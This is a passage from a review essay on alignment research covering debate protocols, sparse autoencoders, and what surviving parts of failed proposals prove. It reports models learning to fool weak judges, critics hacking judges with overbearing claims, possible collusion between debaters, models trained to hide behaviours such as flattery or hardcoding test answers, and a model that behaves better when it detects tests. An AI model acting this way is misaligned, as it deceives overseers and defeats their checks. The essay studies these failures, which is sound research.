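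The condition that the prover can answer every subclaim is also demanding. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts often know things from experience that they can't justify step by step to a layperson. An AI system could recognise a dangerous plan without being able to answer the smaller questions a person would need to ask about it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't help with this kind of knowledge.

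The proof also doesn't show that training would find a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one exists by describing a procedure for building it, but the procedure uses the true answers, and they say it can't actually be run. The bound on the computation the estimator needs contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the guarantee is practical only if each claim depends on very few others.

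The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

### What the experiments have tested

Most experiments use a simpler game, in which one system proposes an answer, another may criticise it, and the judge reads everything. Nobody breaks a long argument into pieces. These experiments can show whether criticism helps a judge, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

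The 2018 paper tested debate on a toy problem, in which two programs competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Results with language were less impressive. According to a survey of the field in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in 2022 short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about long texts. A year later, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, one group had good results when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and another had mixed results without this advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024)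 reported the first success in making judges more accurate by training the debaters, after an earlier attempt had failed.

In recent experiments, whether debate helped depended heavily on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that on problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate beat consultancy, in which a single system argues its case without an opponent, only if the judge was already capable enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The fall could be due to chance (p = .068).

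*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some indirect support for the idea that lying is harder. But its questions were subjective, with no known right answers, so it can't show that debate leads judges to the truth. A system with a confident false belief would presumably have the same advantage.

The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge without seeing the correct answers. When the stronger model trained alone, it learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. When it trained against a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent,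 so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that figure and the peak from training alone.

Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the small improvement of two percentage points, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also tried an even weaker judge. The model fooled it sooner, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

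Debate worked in these experiments only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge and won almost every debate. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a critic that wrote in bold capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They don't object to a critic that lies, because developers will use only the first system's answer and want that answer to withstand the harshest criticism. But they recognise that the word limit might also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

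Another team had the same problem a month earlier. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* describes a single set of training runs on school competition problems, in which debate improved answers more than consultancy did when the judge was weak. But the critic learned to attack every answer, right or wrong. In the longer version of the game, it agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The researchers suggest simultaneous closing statements and penalties for false criticism, but worry that they may end up playing "whack-a-mole".

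It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from two systems improving together, as the 2018 proposal intended. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, from 2026, imitates training by generating several attempts and keeping the one that does best with the judge. Extra rounds made the judge harder to fool, but improving both sides had no measurable benefit over improving only the proposer against a fixed critic. If this holds for real training, the useful component is a fixed critic, a much more modest idea than debate. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit appeared during training, but they didn't compare their critic with a fixed one in their main experiment.

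### A failed test of the second repair

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and asked questions about passages often several thousand words long. A stronger AI model replaced the human judge. The prover was supposed to learn to expose the estimator's mistakes, and the estimator was supposed to learn to give accurate probabilities.

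Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and the 1-billion-parameter prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about even odds.

Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the protocol, but they also call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale. Their evidence doesn't support that explanation. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show how a prover that did learn would eventually behave. They also trained the estimator on the stronger model's verdicts about individual subclaims, whereas the protocol gives a verdict only at the end. They acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their results suggest that the protocol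 is hard to use, but don't affect the theorem.

### Would a perfect repair be enough?

Some critics think no version of scalable oversight now under study will help align systems much more capable than people, even indirectly by making it safer to use AI for alignment research. One reason for this view is that debate works only if both systems try to win, and two misaligned systems could agree to deceive the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its weaknesses unless something in the training prevents it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate succeeded most often at a fixed gap in ability, but that every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

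Defenders of debate expect each generation of AI to help supervise the training of the next, starting with systems that aren't yet misaligned enough to conspire. They don't usually propose putting a person in charge of a superhuman system in one step. Anyone who plans to give alignment research to AI will also need some way to oversee it, so learning how the available methods fail is useful.

The critics are right that no experiment so far justifies confidence in debate when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. In the DeepMind study, the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the validation problems by itself, compared with 74.7 per cent for the best system trained by debate, so the result is evidence only about a slightly weaker judge. Debate might be worth using to supervise slightly stronger systems even if it eventually stops working, provided that developers can tell when it has.

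### How much was repaired?

The two repairs do best on openness. Christiano helped to publish the flaw in his own proposal, both repair papers state what the original got wrong, and the second reports the error in its own first version. The repairs do less well at answering the original objection. Doubly-efficient debate answers it only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Prover-estimator debate stops the dishonest debater from winning, but makes some honest arguments lose.

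Neither repair has passed an independent test of whether it can handle obfuscated arguments in practice, and Guan and Hou's attempt did not get far enough to provide one. In theory, prover-estimator debate improves on the older methods for stable arguments, which has some value as theoretical work, but no experiment has shown it beating a baseline. The DeepMind result does beat a baseline, but it comes from a simple game that uses neither repair, so it doesn't show that either repair works.

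Debate had few earlier successes when Barnes and Christiano found the flaw. It had a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power and an experiment with pixels. By Meehl's standard, this record didn't justify much of a defence, so the repairs have to be judged as new ideas.

Other researchers have begun to use the first repair. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends its mathematical framework to a single system with no opponent. This is a good sign for the framework as a component, but an odd one for debate, since the new work removes the second debater. Prover-estimator debate has a stopping condition for a training run, because developers can tell that training has failed if the prover's average reward falls below a known level. The research programme doesn't seem to have one, and it would be useful to set one before the patches for overbearing critics accumulate. Those patches are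 all needed because the critic gains by persuading the judge whether or not it is right.

The repairs are real improvements in the theory of debate, not just excuses, because they include proofs of new results and are explicit about what they give up. But they haven't restored the original promise that a judge could supervise an argument of any size if a human could check each step, and nobody has yet shown that the second repair can be trained. A fair test would include false arguments whose flaws neither system can find. Experimenters could build as many of these as they wanted from products of two large primes, and they would know where each flaw was because they chose the primes.

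## What was kept when sparse autoencoders failed practical tests?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly in experiments after researchers had spent about two years improving them, whereas debate ran into theoretical problems before anyone had used it to train a large model. Since then, defenders of SAEs have mostly made the narrower claim that they are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

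### A dictionary for a model's activity

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Most of these numbers are hard to interpret individually because each responds to many unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model gives each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. This would let the model represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, as long as only a few are present at once.

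An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the SAE for using large or numerous entries. Some designs instead keep only the k largest entries. A typical dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 entries, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time.

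Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for rain, (0, 1) for Paris and (0.6, 0.8) for legal language. The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × rain + 4 × Paris, or as 5 × legal language. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours legal language. But the model may have been representing rain in Paris, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

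SAEs are trained without labels for their entries, so researchers work out what an entry means by looking at the texts that activate it, or by asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Early examples included entries for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic increased the strength of an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model then brought up the bridge in all its answers.

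Researchers originally hoped that an SAE's entries would be the model's true concepts. They could then break down the model's thinking into those concepts and look for deception directly. The SAE was one component of this plan, whose central claim was that a list of true concepts exists and that SAEs could recover it.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. One reason they gave for running it was that they and much of their field had put a lot of energy into SAEs, but nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the results against. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help detect deception, SAEs should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

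The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the output is yes. People supply labelled examples, and training finds the weights that best separate the yes cases from the no cases. A probe takes little compute, but it can detect only what its labels describe.

Smith and colleagues expected an ordinary, or dense, probe to do well on examples like those it had trained on, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A dense probe can use any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas a sparse probe can use only a few SAE entries. If those entries were real concepts, the sparse probe should rely on the relevant ones rather than on accidental patterns.

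They tested this by trying to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted help with something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying, such as by telling it to play a role. Some harmless prompts contained the same harmful words but asked the model only to count them. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the test on unfamiliar prompts, which came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

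The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries, a probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped for an advantage. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat, but fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap.

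The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe also did much worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

These results don't show that the SAE had found the wrong concepts. As Smith and colleagues point out, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE should have no entry for it and the probe was combining many smaller concepts. Either way, a developer who wants to catch harmful requests should use the probe.

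SAEs did help with one part of the project by showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the SAEs, since the dense probe might otherwise have relied on the brackets and done worse.

### More tasks, same result

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 tasks, so its results are less likely to reflect an unlucky choice of task. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a wholly independent check.

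The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had five other methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. In ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when it was an option, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. A method can look best on validation data by luck, so adding options can make the final choice worse.

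Kantamneni and colleagues then tried harder conditions, where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels at random. They also tested eight tasks on altered examples, such as prompts in another language. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any condition. The probes helped reveal mislabelled data, but the researchers found that simple methods could do this too.

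SAEs also did badly at changing what a model does. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Wu and colleagues tried to make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Turning up the best SAE feature worked less well than fine-tuning the model or asking it to mention the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did change a model's behaviour, but it didn't compare SAEs with these other methods.

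### Good scores from random parts

These tests showed that SAEs were less useful than researchers had hoped, but did not settle whether their entries were real concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well another AI system could describe their entries.

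A model with random weights still receives real text, so an SAE could find entries for particular words without finding anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has recovered features the model uses. They recommend routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random models, and measuring how abstract the entries are.

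In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known concepts to test directly whether SAEs could recover them. For the concepts, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then added about 20 of them together to make each activation. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 entries each and counted how many of the original directions each one found.

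When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them. Their reconstructions still explained 71 per cent of the variance in the data. The often-quoted figure of 9 per cent leaves out the fourth design, TopK, which recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while a popular variant, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. These results are a serious failure for most of the designs, but they don't show that the whole approach is hopeless.

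The SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions, and nearly all the ones they missed were rare. The directions' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. Learning a direction that is almost never active does little to reduce an SAE's training loss. If SAEs trained on real models work the same way, they could miss the concepts a safety researcher most wants to find, because a model may rarely plan to deceive.

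Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of their parts at or near random values. The scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

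The partly random SAEs could still learn a good deal. In the version that came closest to fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. It could therefore reach a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The table shows that standard scores can't separate SAEs that learned freely from SAEs with severe limits on what they could learn, but it doesn't show that the freely trained SAEs learned nothing.

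As recently as October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* described SAE dictionaries as inconsistent and cited further failures on synthetic data. Inconsistency matters because if two runs of a method give different dictionaries, they can't both be the one true list of concepts. The paper proposes a different method, sparse coding, to find concepts more reliably.

### What DeepMind kept

Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but said it wouldn't have been enough by itself to make them change direction. They were also influenced by other groups' failures and by a lack of successes. They argued that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat a baseline. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It kept them as a tool, mainly for investigating puzzling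 behaviour and faults in datasets.

This is close to how the sunk-cost rule says a group should behave. The team didn't use its investment as a reason to continue, and it said the field's large spending had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform interpretability. Nor did it throw away a tool that still had uses. It said it might return if someone made real progress on the main faults, and it named a newer design, Matryoshka SAEs, as an encouraging sign. (Matryoshka was one of the three designs that later recovered so few directions in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.)

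In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now practised "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems for their importance to safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task gives researchers something to measure on today's models that should improve as they get closer to their real goal. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving SAE reconstructions, because it couldn't say how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

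The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it could often detect that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers removed a direction associated with detecting tests from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They found the direction with a simple method that compares activations, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would make this easier.

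The team now advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and to set a time limit on open-ended exploration. It tries to get a good indication within two weeks of whether a direction is working. Unlike most of the groups discussed so far, it applies a stopping condition to ordinary projects as well as to an agenda's final goal.

### Objections to the change

Some critics think the team has given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes two ways to score interpretability research, by what it teaches us about a model and by whether it improves a chosen measurement. It warns that the second will crowd out the first. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers who do it then have to compete with methods that don't require it. The research that scores best survives, even if other research would have taught them more.

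DeepMind's team partly answers this by saying that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another to find it. The team also says some researchers should keep doing basic science, but thinks too many are drawn to it because it's enjoyable.

Leo Gao, of OpenAI, defends the original goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says researchers have been finding simpler and more faithful explanations of parts of networks, and that such understanding makes it much easier to tell what has gone wrong. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the pragmatic work belongs to. It argues that full understanding could in principle guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, but does not see how a collection of useful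 tools would change the situation that much. Others reply that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that we can greatly reduce a risk without eliminating it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that research has to deal with actual behaviour, but argues that both sides miss something.

The critics are right that comparisons with today's baselines can lead researchers to abandon a slow-developing idea too early. But this argument is a better defence of ambitious interpretability in general than of SAEs. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, SAEs had to find concepts that were definitely there, not improve a practical measurement, and most of the designs did badly.

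Adrià Garriga-Alonso defends SAEs more directly in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He thinks the field has overcorrected, because a good share of SAE entries make sense even though many don't, and researchers can trace how a model reaches an answer as long as they keep track of what the SAE fails to reconstruct. He takes Heap and colleagues' result as evidence that automatic descriptions of entries are still poor, and expects them to improve with better AI. He also suggests new ways to train SAEs, such as letting them use the preceding tokens to choose their entries.

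He admits that SAEs didn't help his own research at all, which makes him more credible but doesn't strengthen his argument. He calls SAEs the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts, and says that finding those concepts is the only way to understand the model fully. Even if both claims are true, the best available method may not be good enough to deserve much more work. His reading of Heap and colleagues also can't explain the synthetic test, which measured recovery without using any descriptions.

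### Discovering what nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are still useful by distinguishing two ways of using them. In the failed tests, they say, researchers already knew which concept they wanted, such as harmful intent, and used an SAE to detect or change it. In the successful tests, researchers used an SAE to find concepts they hadn't thought of. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

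The paper's main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. Suppose a newspaper wants to know what makes people click on headlines:

1. An SAE turns each headline into a short list of active entries.
2. A statistical model selects the entries that best predict clicks.
3. A language model compares headlines that activate a selected entry with headlines that don't, and describes the difference.

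One resulting hypothesis might be that headlines about protests get more clicks. Movva and colleagues found that their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model and counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people wrote the hypothesis paper and the position paper, so they had their own successful use of SAEs to defend.

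Peng and colleagues give a sensible reason for the difference. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't find one that nobody has named. An SAE provides thousands of candidates. An error rate that would make it a bad detector matters little here, because researchers can check a candidate concept by labelling the texts for it directly, and then they no longer need the SAE.

They explain the failures by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation. This fits DeepMind's experiment with reconstructions, but it doesn't explain why SAEs gave no advantage on unfamiliar examples, where researchers had hoped that discarding irrelevant information would help.

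In their second example, researchers at Anthropic had a language model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Using a close relative of an SAE, they found that entries for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. The model seemed to have selected its rhyme in advance, and experiments that altered its activity confirmed this. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe to detect such planning.

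### Was discovery an afterthought?

Defenders of SAEs had the idea of using them for discovery before the failures, so we should trust it more than if they had thought of it afterwards. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) contrasted probes, which need labelled concepts, with SAEs, which can discover concepts without labels. A month later *Discover-then-Name* (2024) used an SAE to find the concepts in an image model before giving them names. DeepMind's team also listed hypothesis generation among the promising signs when it published its negative results.

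The retreat from using SAEs on known concepts did come after the failed tests. *Discover-then-Name* acted on the concepts it had found by building a classifier from them. Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team both expected SAEs to help with probing, and none of them treated discovery as the only thing SAEs should be used for. Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts had therefore been predicted, but their claim that SAEs are less useful for acting on known ones describes results they already knew.

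The position paper's advice against using SAEs to act on known concepts has since weakened. The paper's original title, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) still cites, was *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The version published in 2026 keeps only the advice to use SAEs to discover unknowns and says, citing several recent successes, that they may be useful for known concepts too. This is a fair response to new evidence, but it means that success or failure with known concepts can no longer count against the claim, which can now be wrong only about discovery.

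### Do SAEs win at discovery?

That part does predict something. On new tasks where people have to find an unknown concept, SAEs should beat simpler methods.

The best evidence for this comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, and used an SAE with 65,536 entries to label each one. To compare two sets of documents, they looked for the entries whose frequencies differed most. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other AI models. On average, their method found larger differences than language models that read the texts and proposed differences, an approach that cost two to eight times as much.

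In another experiment, the researchers hid ten texts with an odd pattern, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method picked out such patterns, but a language model found them unreliably and sometimes missed them when the same texts came in a different order. Two co-authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had helped write DeepMind's negative report, so they almost certainly knew that a baseline was needed. But the researchers built the baselines themselves, and other people might build stronger ones.

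*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends Movva and colleagues' method so that researchers can account for other variables when selecting entries. The discovery claim has therefore led to further work as well as arguments about old results.

Both successes concern patterns in text. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Llama only reads the documents, which can come from any source. Finding such patterns can help safety research, since developers need to study their models' outputs and training data, but it is a different task from finding out what a model is hiding.

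In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested that task. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. The investigator wasn't told what to look for, so by Peng and colleagues' distinction SAEs should have been useful.

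Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any type of model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs without an extra tool, and in 58 per cent when a second AI system wrote varied openings for the model to continue. This second method doesn't require looking inside the model.

In one case an SAE did make a large difference. Some models were sceptical about laws to regulate AI, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary questioning alone. With an SAE, which showed active entries about AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15, so the SAE was still a poor choice of tool.

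The investigator was partly to blame for the SAE tool's poor results. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, and the SAE found entries about the format of such problems. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed the hint. The SAE tool also used only 50 general prompts, which might not have brought out behaviour that appears in special circumstances. Still, the other tools had the same investigator, and some did much better.

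Jiang and colleagues had used SAEs from the same company, Goodfire, for the same layer of the same Llama model. An SAE can therefore be good at finding patterns in a large collection of documents but bad at uncovering what a model has learned to hide. Peng and colleagues' distinction places both tasks in the same category.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduced a competitor to SAEs that has no dictionary and instead stores 26 million activations, each with the text that produced it. To interpret a new activation, an AI agent looks up similar ones, works out what their texts have in common, subtracts that theme and searches again. On short Wikipedia passages and summaries of bills before Congress, the agent found more of the main concepts than an SAE did, with a coverage gain of up to 1.9 times.

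The comparison had some weaknesses. The first database contained few legal texts and did poorly on the bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added more. They treat this flexibility as an advantage, which it is, but they made no similar change to the SAE. The SAE had trained on about a billion activations, though, nearly 40 times as many as the agent had in its database. They also used a general-purpose SAE, whereas Movva and colleagues trained one on each dataset, and they asked for the main concepts in a passage instead of concepts that predict an outcome. Their result doesn't overturn the earlier success with headlines, but it weakens the idea that simple methods can't discover unknown concepts.

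The question may also be reopening for another discovery task, comparing models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues, *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*, which Nanda also co-authored.

The discovery claim is therefore partly right. SAEs can suggest patterns in text that people wouldn't have thought to look for, and in at least two comparisons they did this better than the alternatives. There is much less evidence that they are the best way to discover what happens inside a model, and most tests from 2026 suggest they are not.

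For someone who already has an SAE, this may be enough. Jiang and colleagues' cost figures cover the text that the models processed but not the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had released for free. Researchers who want to explore documents with an existing SAE can reasonably ignore the training cost, because it is sunk. A team deciding whether to train a new one needs to include that cost, and should first find out whether a database and a search would meet its needs.

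## Does a surviving part show that the original proposal was right?

When part of a failed alignment proposal turns out to work, its authors may feel vindicated. Philosophers have argued about a similar inference from the history of science since the 1980s. Many of them think that a theory which keeps making successful predictions is probably at least roughly true, because its success would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked this view and listed theories that had been successful but were false, such as the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric.

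Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered that only some parts of a theory produce its successes. In their view, scientists have kept those parts of old theories and dropped the rest, so success is still a sign of truth, but only for the parts that produced it. For example, scientists who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric found rules for how much heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. These rules still work, although caloric doesn't exist.

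Kyle Stanford objected that defenders identify the productive parts only by looking at what later scientists kept. They are then bound to find that the productive parts survived, because that is how they chose them. Stanford wanted a test that scientists could have applied to a theory while they still believed all of it.

### Light without the ether

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. He assumed that light is a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance filling all space. For light that falls straight onto glass from air, his equations give the reflected fraction as ((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))², where n is the speed of light in air divided by its speed in glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the surface reflects (0.5 ÷ 2.5)², or 4 per cent, of the light. Physicists now derive the same equations from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism,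 in which light is a vibration of electric and magnetic fields and needs no ether.

John Worrall used this case to answer Laudan. He argued that Fresnel was right about the mathematical relations and wrong about what was vibrating. The survival of the equations therefore supports a claim about how light behaves, but not the claim that the ether exists.

Fresnel's theory had also made a risky prediction. Siméon Poisson, who didn't believe the theory, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. By the standards of Popper and Lakatos this was an excellent result, yet the ether that the theory relied on doesn't exist.

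The case also gives Stanford some support. Maxwell and most other physicists of his century would have called the ether essential, though it looks idle now, because they thought a wave needed something to travel through. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers develops both sides of the dispute and considers a method for identifying at least some idle parts in advance. One way is to ask whether the successful prediction would still follow from a weaker assumption. Fresnel's 4 per cent depends on how the size and energy of the vibration carry over from air to glass, not on what is vibrating. A careful physicist could have noticed this in 1830. The same question is useful for alignment proposals, because proposers often say in advance which part is supposed to make the plan safe.

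### How much does a working part prove?

Suppose we think that a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that one of its components is certain to work if the proposal is right. We then find that the component works. The less likely it was to work if the proposal was wrong, the more this finding should raise our 10 per cent estimate.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals like this one, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. If the component would work in 60 per cent of the wrong ones, it works in 540 of them and in all 100 of the right ones. The chance that a proposal with a working component is right is then 100 ÷ 640, or about 16 per cent. If the component would work in only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance is 100 ÷ 190, or about 53 per cent.

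| Chance that the part works if the proposal is wrong | Proposal starts at 10% | Proposal starts at 1% | Proposal already refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 60% | 16% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% | 0% |

If critics have already refuted the proposal, none of the thousand is right, and no number of working components can change that. Often a critic's argument leaves a small chance that the proposal is right, as in the column that starts at 1 per cent. A surprising success can then count as evidence for the proposal, but its defenders still need to answer the critic.

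It also matters when people choose the part. Suppose a wrong proposal has ten components, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working anyway. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A defender who waits to see which component works before pointing to it therefore gives us almost no evidence, and our estimate that the proposal was right should rise only from 10 to about 11 per cent. If the defender had named that component beforehand, and the proposal required it to work, the estimate should rise to 36 per cent.

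It is hard to estimate the chance that the part would have worked even if the original proposal was wrong. Almost any success looks inevitable in hindsight, so it helps to find out what people who rejected the proposal expected at the time.

### What iterated amplification promised

Iterated amplification is Christiano's plan for building a strong overseer from many copies of a weaker one. Hubinger defines its basic step as a person answering a question with access to a model. Developers then train the model to imitate the answers the person and model produce together, give the improved model back to the person, and repeat.

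Suppose the person has ten minutes for each question and can ask the model five smaller questions. The model is untrained at first, so the person works alone, and training produces a model that imitates one ten-minute session. In the next round the person consults this model five times, so the new model imitates the work of six sessions, and the round after that brings the total to 31. After ten rounds, if nothing has gone wrong, the model answers as if about 2.4 million sessions, or 46 years of continuous work, had gone into each question, although nobody has spent more than ten minutes on any of them.

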